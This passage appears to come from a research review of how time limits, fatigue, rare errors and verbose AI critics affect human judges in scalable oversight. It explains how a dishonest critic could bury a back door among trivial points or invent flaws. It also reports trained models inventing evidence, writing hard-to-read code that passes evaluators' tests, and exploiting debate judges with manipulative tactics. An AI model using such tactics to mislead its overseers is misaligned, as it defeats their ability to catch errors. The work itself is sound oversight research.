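| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
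| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Misses tripled with no change in d′. Each false alarm rate is based on fewer than ten false alarms, so the almost perfect agreement in d′ is partly luck. However, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while d′ did not change significantly. Professional radiologists and security officers shifted about as much as novices. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

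The usual explanation is that people learn what to expect. As targets become rarer, they demand more evidence before reporting one and give up searching sooner. Fleck and Mitroff's simpler explanation is that people get into the habit of pressing the "nothing there" key and press it before they can stop themselves. When the researchers let their other ten participants take back their previous answer, this group's miss rate at 2% prevalence fell from 27% to 10%, no higher than at 10% prevalence. However, the option to correct an answer did not remove the effect in three later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage. Lapses of attention may also contribute. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared 10% and 50% prevalence in 60 people and attributes most of the misses to wandering attention.

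Slips of the finger can't explain much in slow, careful work. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took under three seconds per image, while radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and a 2003 study of radiologists had found no significant effect of prevalence. But in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), expert readers of mammograms missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical practice and only 12% of the same cancers in a set with many more positive cases. This is the most worrying result for AI review because the readers were skilled, they chose their own pace, and the images stayed in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that images don't stay in view in vigilance experiments.

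A particular kind of flaw can be much rarer than flaws in general. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a mobile game based on airport screening in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. A code reviewer who finds a bug every day might still overlook the first deliberate back door to appear in a year.

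One remedy is to plant known targets and tell people afterwards whether they found them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that this reduced misses, but the benefit depended on how often the planted targets were of the same type as the real one. Participants had learned to look for the features of the planted targets, and hadn't become more willing to report targets in general. Planting off-by-one errors in code may therefore do little to help reviewers notice back doors.

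### Tiredness

Unlike the vigilance decrement, tiredness affects work that keeps people busy. In an early and extreme demonstration, *Mental Fatigue* (Arai, 1912), Tsuru Arai multiplied pairs of four-digit numbers in her head for about twelve hours a day, four days in a row. By the end of a day, each problem took her roughly twice as long as at the start.

Fatigue has much smaller effects on more ordinary work. *Cognitive fatigue influences students' performance on standardized tests* (Sievertsen, Gino and Piovesan, 2016) analysed about two million test results from Danish schools. Scores fell by 0.9% of a standard deviation for each hour later in the day that pupils were tested. At that rate, a four-hour delay would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 49th. A break of 20 to 30 minutes raised scores by 1.7% of a standard deviation. These pupils were not sitting tests all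 day, so continuous judging might be more tiring.

*An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (Kurzban et al., 2013) argues that mental tiredness is a feeling that something else would now be a better use of the mind. Another view is that mental work wears down some capacity that only rest restores. If Kurzban and colleagues are right, better pay or more interesting cases might help a tired judge as much as a break.

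Tiredness would mostly reduce how much a judge can read or lower the judge's sensitivity (d′). If an average reader slows down by 10%, a 3,000-word transcript takes over a minute longer to read. The resulting errors are random unless the judge starts skipping later turns and one side always speaks last. Practice has the opposite effect, and raised judges' accuracy by about four points in the single-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues.

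### Decision fatigue

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole hearings. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) studied 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges, whose two daily food breaks divided the day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions had drained the judges, who then chose the easier option of denying the request.

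The order of the cases may also explain the decline in favourable rulings. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, found that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. These prisoners won 15% of their cases, compared with 35% for prisoners who had a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, pointed out that favourable rulings took about 7 minutes, compared with 5 for unfavourable ones. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will hear mostly short ones then, and short ones are more often refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that such planning could produce part of the decline without any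 fatigue.

The effect is also implausibly large. If the merits of the cases follow a normal distribution, a drop in the grant rate from 65% to 5% means that the threshold for granting a case rose by two standard deviations within a couple of hours. Few manipulations in psychology have effects that large, and people would have noticed long ago if professionals became that much harsher before every meal.

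The theory behind decision fatigue, called ego depletion, has also held up poorly. It holds that self-control and decision-making draw on a single limited supply of willpower. The experiment that made it famous (Baumeister and colleagues, 1998) had only 67 participants. Hungry students who had to eat radishes while ignoring freshly baked chocolate biscuits gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while students who could eat the chocolate lasted 19.

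Two large replications of ego depletion, using different tasks, found effects that were not distinguishable from zero. Hagger and colleagues (2016) found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations in 2,141 participants across 23 laboratories, and Vohs and colleagues (2021) found 0.06 in 3,531 participants across 36 laboratories. Laboratory tasks last only minutes, so these results don't rule out an effect after a day of hard decisions. But *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson and colleagues, 2025) tested for one among professionals at a national medical telephone service and found evidence against it.

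The evidence against ego depletion leaves little reason to expect that a judge will start choosing a default answer just because they have already decided many debates. It doesn't count against the vigilance decrement or the low-prevalence effect, which people have observed directly, whatever explains them.

### Judging when most answers are correct

Of the four effects, the low-prevalence effect matters most for AI oversight, because AI systems that are good enough to deploy will be right most of the time. It can't arise in the usual debate experiment, where judges choose between one right and one wrong answer and neither side is right more often than the other. It could arise if one AI, Alice, always proposes an answer and another, Bob, always objects. If Alice's answers are right 90% of the time, a judge who has noticed this will start each debate leaning towards Alice.

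When Alice is usually right, a weak judge can make fewer errors by leaning strongly towards accepting her answers. A judge with a d′ of 1 would be right 69% of the time if half the answers were right. If Alice is right in 90% of debates, this judge makes the fewest errors at a criterion of 2.2, which means accepting about 95% of her wrong answers. The judge is then right 90.1% of the time, compared with 90% for someone who accepts every answer without reading the debate. A more skilled judge, with a d′ of 2, would still accept 54% of the wrong answers at the criterion that minimizes their errors.

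The shift helps whichever side the judge's default favours. It protects Alice when she is wrong, but also when she is right and Bob is making up objections, so it doesn't favour dishonesty in particular. Alice doesn't cause the shift by how she argues in any one debate, but she can exploit it if her behaviour in one debate affects how the judge approaches the next. A system that gives honest answers to 99 questions has made the judge more likely to accept a false answer to the hundredth. Bob is the honest side in that last debate, and a longer or clearer rebuttal may not be enough for him to win.

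It is uncertain how far the laboratory results apply to Alice and Bob, partly because the effect depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted considerably more in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. Real reviewers seldom find out, because nobody would need a review if the right answer were already known. Without feedback, the shift can even reverse. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) had people sort dots by colour, faces by how threatening they looked and research proposals by whether they were ethical. As clear examples of a category became rare, people widened it, and began to reject proposals they would have accepted earlier. Deciding whether an argument is sound is more like judging a proposal than finding a hammer in a picture. A reviewer of mostly sound work might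 therefore start rejecting outputs for trivial faults, which would favour a dishonest Bob.

Screeners miss weapons partly because they stop looking too soon. In a debate, Bob tells the judge where to look, but his valid objections are rare because he objects every time and is usually wrong. The judge may therefore stop taking him seriously, as people do with car alarms. AI critics that report many false flaws would make this worse.

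Debate judges also see far fewer cases than Fleck and Mitroff's participants, who saw 1,400 images in about 80 minutes, enough to learn how rare the targets were. At 15 to 20 minutes per debate, a judge gets through six to eight debates in two hours and may not see any wrong answers from Alice, so the judge's expectations will come mainly from the system's reputation or from what the employer says about it. People who rate one short AI output a minute are much closer to baggage screeners, and the low-prevalence effect is more likely to apply to them.

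The best evidence would come from tracking annotators, content moderators or code reviewers through a working session, with known errors mixed into their work. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that did this. For debates, the judging time required is a serious obstacle. To detect a rise in the miss rate from 15% to 30% with the usual 80% power, researchers need about 120 wrong answers in each condition. If only 5% of the answers in one condition are wrong, that condition alone requires 2,400 debates, which take 600 to 800 hours to judge. The same number of short outputs, at a minute each, would take about 40 hours.

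## AI critics that raise too many points

Critique-assisted review often has no opponent to tell the reviewer which of the critic's points are wrong, so a long list can waste the reviewer's time even if the critic is honest.

### Precision and recall

A critic's precision is the share of its points that are real flaws, and its recall is the share of real flaws that it finds. Critics can usually raise recall by listing more points, but the extra points tend to be less reliable.

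Suppose a program has five real flaws and the reviewer has 20 minutes. Each point takes 4 minutes to check, so the reviewer can check five, chosen at random.

| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Points listed | 5 | 20 |
| Real flaws among them | 2 | 4 |
| Precision | 40% | 20% |
| Recall | 40% | 80% |
| Real flaws confirmed, on average | 2 | 1 |

The long list has twice the recall, but the reviewer confirms half as many flaws and has a 28% chance of confirming none. Once a list is longer than the reviewer can check, higher recall no longer helps, because the expected number of confirmed flaws is the number of checks multiplied by the precision.

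This changes if the critic puts its best points first. With a perfect ranking, a reviewer who checked the first five points on the long list would confirm all four real flaws. Long lists do harm when neither the critic nor the reviewer can tell which points deserve checking, or when the critic ranks them dishonestly.

Each check may also take longer than four minutes. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The work took 469 hours, or nine and a half minutes per criticism. At that rate, a judge could check only two criticisms in 20 minutes.

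Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for deciding whether a point is worth raising. They developed it for the AI code reviewer that OpenAI uses and sells. If *p* is the probability that the point is correct, its expected value is

*p* × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − *p*) × (damage from a false alarm).

Suppose checking a point takes 4 minutes and a false alarm does as much harm as losing a further 10 minutes. If the point is about a serious bug that would take an hour to fix later, it is worth raising when it is more than 20% likely to be right. If it is about a minor flaw that would take only 5 minutes to fix later, the threshold rises to 93%. A critic should therefore mention trivial flaws only when it is almost certain of them.

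### Early experiments with AI critics

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether AI critiques help people find flaws in summaries. Paid labellers read a summary of some aspect of a text and wrote as many criticisms as they could. Assisted labellers also saw up to eight AI critiques, sorted by how helpful the model estimated each one to be.

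When writers had planted a flaw in a summary, labellers found it 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of assisted labellers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted labellers. Precision hardly changed, but assisted labellers wrote more criticisms. The figures imply that valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

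Labellers had no time limit and were told to take long enough to be thorough, so the experiment doesn't show whether eight critiques would still help someone in a hurry. It also doesn't show how often the critic led people to judge a sound summary too harshly. When the summaries came from an AI, assisted labellers found something to criticise in 78% of them, up from 54%, and lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Nobody had an independent record of which of those summaries deserved the criticism.

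In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a code critic based on GPT-4, largely on programs in which contractors had planted subtle bugs. It caught more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include nitpicks or invented bugs.

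McAleese and colleagues could choose where CriticGPT stood on this trade-off. For each program, they generated 28 candidate critiques and selected the one with the highest value of

(predicted quality) + *λ* × (number of passages criticised).

A larger *λ* favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also report more nonexistent ones. McAleese and colleagues said they did not know which setting would be best for human reviewers. The best setting presumably depends on how much time the reviewers have.

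They also tested human–AI teams, in which a contractor edited a draft critique from CriticGPT. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added their own. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's but contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs, a better combination than CriticGPT achieved alone at any length setting. The teams' critiques still contained more of these problems than critiques by people working without AI.

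Contractors did this filtering with plenty of time and few comments to check. They spent a median of about 50 minutes writing a critique, and CriticGPT commented on only four passages on average. A contractor with 20 minutes and 20 comments might delete a much smaller share of the false ones.

### What AI critics do to reviewers' time and accuracy

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) measured both time and accuracy in a controlled experiment. The researchers planted flaws in small programs, and 29 developers wrote 72 reviews of them. Developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch, a third starting from a review by GPT-4, and a third starting from a review that listed exactly the planted flaws. The researchers had prepared this last review but told developers it came from an AI.

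| Starting point | Planted flaws in a typical final review | Mean time | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 42 minutes | 37 minutes |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 56 minutes | 42 minutes |
| List of all planted flaws | 100% | 57 minutes | 50 minutes |

Neither kind of AI review saved time. The differences were not statistically significant, and with 24 reviews per condition the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. But even a perfect list takes time to read and check, and the developers did not know theirs was perfect.

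GPT-4 listed an average of 8.8 points, and developers kept 89% of them. Their final reviews contained more issues than reviews written from scratch (11.8 compared with 7.7), but most of the extra ones were minor. GPT-4's reviews included 42% of the planted flaws on average, and developers who started from them found hardly any others. They focused on the lines GPT-4 mentioned, while developers who started from scratch looked in more varied places. A critic can therefore influence both which flaws a reviewer checks and which ones the reviewer never looks for.

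If several reviewers see the same critique, they may miss the same flaws. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small study in which four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to establish the effect, but if it is real, adding reviewers who see the same critique will do little to correct a misleading one.

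*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT-4, now an old model, suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as human reviewers but spotted only 10% of the problems the humans had reported. Newer critics do better. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, while the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. However, the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer and tended to exaggerate minor problems. Their instructions also limited them to five points per paper, so the result doesn't show how precise they would be with longer lists.

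Long comments are still a problem when people use AI critics at work. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang et al., 2025) analysed more than 22,000 AI comments on code and found that concise ones were more likely to lead to changes. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari et al., 2026) studied 54,791 comments and found that developers were less likely to act on long and complex ones. The strongest predictor of action was whether the comment suggested a fix. These are correlations, and long comments may concern problems that are harder to fix. The second study also counted a comment as useful if a developer marked it as resolved, which doesn't prove that the flaw was real.

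*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at a major AI conference. Participants valued the reviews' thoroughness but complained that verbosity and nitpicking created extra work. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 28% said that AI feedback was difficult or slow to verify at least half the time, and 54% said that it was incomplete at least half the time. Shorter lists of comments would make verification easier but could make the feedback less complete.

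### When checking makes people more confident

Reviewers can check an answer at length and still miss that it is wrong. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-answer questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, then read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimates. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. About half also received six research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them evaluate its answer.

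Participants were right 74% of the time without the research questions and 73% with them, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so after about 16 hours of research each, participants were no more accurate than if they had accepted all its answers without reading them. On average, their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right.

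The research questions resembled the points of a critic with low precision. For answers GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought that on average 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Someone who tried to follow up all six questions in 20 minutes had just over three minutes for each.

Participants spent time on research and became more confident in wrong answers, so lack of effort is a poor explanation for these errors. Prior belief in the AI explains why they started out confident, but it can't by itself explain why their confidence grew. If people weigh evidence correctly, research lowers their average confidence in wrong answers, whatever they believed beforehand.

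For example, suppose someone is 75% sure of the AI's answer, and a search turns up contrary evidence for 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Finding nothing should raise their confidence to 82%, and finding contrary evidence should lower it to 43%. Across the wrong answers, their average confidence should fall to 66%.

Participants seem to have overestimated how much their research could tell them. Many explained that they trusted GPT-4's answer because their research had not contradicted it. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Inexperience may also have contributed, because someone who knows little about surgery may overestimate the chance that a short search would expose a mistake. The experiment can't separate these causes, because it did not vary the research time and everyone saw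 the AI's answer before researching. The results still suggest that extra time alone won't fix the problem.

### Alarm fatigue

If a critic has low precision, people may also start to respond more slowly to its later reports or ignore them. People tend to do the same with alarms after many have required no action, which is called alarm fatigue.

The best-known examples come from hospitals. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital* (Bonafide et al., 2015) describes 210 hours of video observation of 36 nurses, during which 5,070 alarms sounded. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the ordinary ward required no action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when that patient's monitor had produced more of these unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours.

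The study was observational, so a heavy workload could have caused both the more frequent alarms and the nurses' slower responses. The delay may also have been reasonable. If only one alarm in a hundred matters, a nurse may do more good by finishing with another patient first, although the patient whose alarm does matter still waits longer.

Trębacz and colleagues similarly argue that programmers will bypass a noisy code reviewer, and they gave up some recall to make theirs more precise. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, but this figure comes from OpenAI's own account of its product, which doesn't include a comparison with a noisier version.

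In the study of public projects by Cynthia and colleagues, only 1,056 of 15,652 unresolved AI comments, or 7%, had received a reply. Developers may have checked the others and found them wrong, or never read them. To establish alarm fatigue, researchers would have to randomly vary the number of false reports and measure whether reviewers then missed more real ones. In signal detection terms, this would test whether false reports make the reviewer's criterion stricter.

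### Burying flaws or inventing them

The critics in these studies were not trying to deceive anyone. A dishonest critic could hide a serious flaw among trivial ones to get a flawed program accepted, or invent flaws to get a sound program rejected.

Suppose a critic wants to hide a back door, so it lists it alongside 19 true but trivial points, such as confusing variable names. A reviewer who checks five of the 20 points at random has a 75% chance of missing the back door. But the critic could do almost as well by not mentioning it, since unassisted labellers in the study by Saunders and colleagues missed planted flaws 73% of the time. Burying a flaw makes more sense if somebody may later compare the critic's report with a full list of flaws, because the critic will have reported it.

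A critic also can't bury a back door in a long list of points if the judge can easily recognise it there. An average reader can read 20 points of 25 words each in about two minutes, and anyone who sees the words "back door" will check that point first. The critic has to make the flaw sound harmless, perhaps by saying that the login function "accepts an undocumented parameter".

Now suppose the critic invents flaws in a sound program. The reviewer mistakenly believes 10% of the invented flaws after checking them, and rejects the program if even one seems real. The critic then succeeds 10% of the time with one invented flaw and 41% of the time with five. Listing 20 doesn't raise this if the reviewer checks only five and ignores the rest. Listing many flaws could even lower the critic's chance of success, because a reviewer who has found four false reports will probably doubt the fifth.

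Inventing flaws works better for a critic when the reviewer counts unchecked points against the program. It could also work over time by causing alarm fatigue. After fifty false reports about sound programs, a reviewer may ignore the critic's accurate report of a back door.

Checking exposes invented flaws, but trivial flaws pass because they are real. So raising many trivial flaws probably works better against a careful reviewer with too little time, and inventing flaws works better against someone who accepts points without checking. Measuring precision doesn't reveal this use of trivial flaws either, since a critic whose points are all true has a precision of 100% however trivial they are. McAleese and colleagues dealt with this by asking about nitpicks as well as invented bugs, and Kim and colleagues by rating the significance of each correct criticism.

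The evidence that a critic can hide a serious flaw by burying it among minor points is indirect. The experiment by Tufano and colleagues shows that a list of mostly minor points can occupy reviewers without helping them find more serious flaws. This suggests that reviewers would often miss a serious flaw left off the list, but the experiment didn't test whether they overlook one that is on it.

Some evidence suggests that invented flaws get past reviewers. Critiques from McAleese and colleagues' human–AI teams contained more invented flaws than critiques from people working alone, and Saunders and colleagues' assisted labellers submitted more invalid criticisms than unassisted ones. But reviewers don't believe everything a critic reports. McAleese and colleagues also had CriticGPT examine answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed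 that there was a substantial one in only 24% of cases.

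## Whether training teaches models to exploit hurried judges

An AI system can learn to pad its arguments or hide its mistakes without anybody intending it, because training rewards whatever persuades the judge.

### How rewards spread a winning style

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Suppose a dishonest debater happens to pad 1% of its arguments. With the group B judges from the first section, it wins 45% of debates when it pads and 25% when it is brief. In a simple model of training, each style's share grows in proportion to how often it wins, so the odds of padding rise by a factor of 1.8 (45/25) each round.

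| Rounds of training | Padded arguments, group B judges | Padded arguments, group A judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 16% | 1% |
| 10 | 78% | 1% |
| 15 | 99% | 1% |

Padding doesn't spread with group A, whose errors are random. A slight bias has the same effect as a strong one but takes longer. If padding raises the win rate only from 50% to 52%, it takes about 117 rounds for padding to appear in half of the arguments. The model has to try padding occasionally, since training can't reward a style the model never uses.

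Tricks may also be easier to learn than the task itself. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares training on an AI judge's verdicts with training on the correct answers to maths problems. Rewards on practice problems carried over to new problems much better with the AI judge. The researchers suggest that this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on all questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If padding an answer works on a judge for one topic, it should also work for others.

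When the judges are human, the rewards usually come from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict people's ratings. A weakness of hurried raters affects training only if the reward model reproduces it, and the trained model then has to fool people who played no part in its training.

### Evidence from people with three to ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with no instruction to deceive, teaches models to exploit hurried judges. They trained one small language model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. People then evaluated the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which.

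For the reading questions, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 3,750 words. At Brysbaert's average rate, a person can read 714 words in three minutes, less than a fifth of an average passage, and the evaluators also had to read the model's argument. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

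The rewards came from three sources. One reward model for the reading task was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two AI responses. For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who ran an average of 2.4 simple tests. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule's results correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

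| Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | All evaluator errors, before and after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Two easiest tests (programs) | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% | 14.3 points |

The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. The models' answers were hardly more correct than before. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the reward, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. The evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten evaluators and a barely significant increase (p = 0.049).

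The models had learned to cause directional error rather than simply making evaluators more lenient. If correctness stays the same, accepting another wrong answer raises both the approval rate and the evaluators' error rate, while accepting another right answer raises approval but lowers errors. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so practically all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. In signal detection terms, training had made right and wrong programs harder to tell apart.

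Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on the true answers. Correctness then improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. The imperfect reward was therefore responsible, not reinforcement learning itself.

### What the models learned to do

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing. In one case it made up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. It also picked out passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, and it stopped contradicting itself. Before training, the model sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot.

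The programming model learned to write wrong programs that passed the tests evaluators wrote, even though it had never seen those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, which divide a program into named parts, and more complicated branches and loops. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic in the time available had to rely on tests, which these programs tended to pass. Code that takes longer to read per line uses up an evaluator's time, as padding does, but a word count wouldn't reveal it.

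Less effort does not explain the extra errors. Almost all evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions, both before and after the model's training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues did not report whether evaluators who took longer made fewer mistakes, and they could hardly have found out from the reading questions, since so few people finished early.

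The study doesn't show how much the deadline contributed, because everyone had the same time limit for a given task. With the first reward, evaluators were right only 41.5% of the time, worse than guessing. In the deadline model, more of the same evidence would have made them even less accurate. But an average reader could finish the whole passage in 16 minutes and could then more easily recognise an invented quotation.

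The models also may not have learned from hurried judges. The people whose verdicts trained the first reward model had no time limit, yet that model's false positive rate rose as much as any, so training can evidently exploit the mistakes of unhurried people too. Because nobody argued against the models, the study is closer to consultancy than to debate.

### The first successes in training debaters

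An opponent might expose these tricks, so that using them no longer helps a model win. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* gave some early support for this in 2024. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model debated questions about short stories, in two turns each. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts, saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The reward for a speech was the judge's final confidence in the speaker's side.

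Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of the model from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The debaters also quoted 96% more words from the stories, so they seem to have won more often by showing the judge more evidence, although the researchers did not report whether the speeches became longer or contained more claims.

The researchers also trained a consultant in the same way but without an opponent. It became more persuasive, but the judge did not become more accurate. By the end of training, 98% of the material the consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first, although its instructions asked for new material. A second judge, GPT-4o, largely agreed with the first about which debaters were more persuasive (a correlation of 0.98) but agreed much less about the consultants (0.51), so the consultant had apparently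 learned what worked on the first judge in particular.

The opponent's rebuttals probably didn't cause the difference, since one-turn debates, where no rebuttal was possible, produced equally accurate verdicts. Competing with another speech seems to have been enough to make empty repetition a poor strategy.

### When the critic exploits the judge

More recent experiments have trained larger models with a solver and a critic. The solver, Alice, answers a maths problem, and the critic, Bob, tries to convince the judge that she is wrong. Unlike the debaters in the 2024 experiment, Alice chooses her own answer.

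In one 2026 experiment, the debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. Alice's answers became more accurate during training, and they improved more than when she trained without Bob. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge began to reject many more correct answers after about 50 training steps.

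Bob had learned to attack every solution, correct or not, in harsh and emotional language. He would also call a solution correct in his first turn and denounce it in his last, when Alice could no longer reply. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, gave in to these tactics more slowly. The curves come from a single training run for each condition, and the researchers had worked more on the debate instructions than on those for the comparison. They capped each turn at 768 tokens, or roughly 575 words, and did not report whether Bob's turns got longer or contained more claims during training.

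*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, reports a better result with a similar design. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. The debaters, Alice and Bob, were based on a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and each debater's reward was its share of the votes. If Alice got six votes, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

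| Training reward | Alice's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, Alice alone | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The difference in peak accuracy is small. After the peak, Alice's accuracy fell when she trained alone, even though her rewards kept rising, but it stayed near the peak when she trained with Bob. This stability would matter more in practice than the difference in peak accuracy, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

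Bob still learned some bad habits. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he rarely did, because he earned more by attacking. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also complained about trivial ambiguities in the question. These complaints won him a few votes but seldom a majority.

The results of the two 2026 experiments seem to conflict on whether debate makes a judge easier or harder to exploit. The Google DeepMind researchers suggest that the Qwen debaters already did too well on their problems and had too little room to reason. Critique length is another possible explanation. Google DeepMind limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, while the Qwen critic had roughly four to eleven times as much space. No experiment has tested this explanation by changing only the Qwen critic's limit.

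### What carries over to people

AI judges can put more or less work into a verdict, even though they don't get tired or miss deadlines. When Alice trained alone, the Google DeepMind judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The researchers had not changed the judge, so something in Alice's solutions must have caused this. Human judges might also check less when a solution looks finished and is written confidently.

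The same researchers came close to studying a hurried judge when they stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its answer to fewer than 50 words. When Alice trained alone, she learned to exploit this judge sooner. When Bob took part, he easily swayed the judge by making up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. This suggests that a person who judges quickly would also be easier to exploit. However, the weakened judge could probably no longer solve the problems itself, so it resembles someone who lacks both time and knowledge.

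The specific tricks may not work on human judges. Alice's solutions came to include remarks in the judge's voice, such as "The judge is convinced", which would look absurd to most people. Bob's bold type and capital letters might annoy a human judge more than they persuade. But Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved of flawed answers that were assertive or verbose. Their own models also fooled people after training on automatic rewards, so a trick that works on a stand-in for human judgement can work on humans too.

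People may not judge many training debates. A post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* calls quick human verdicts hopelessly impractical for tasks in which one attempt can run to millions of tokens. An average reader would need more than 50 hours to read a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. The researchers expect people to design the debate rules and audit the results instead. The limits of human attention would then matter most in those audits and in any human verdicts that developers use to train the AI judge.

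### Padding and flooding without instructions

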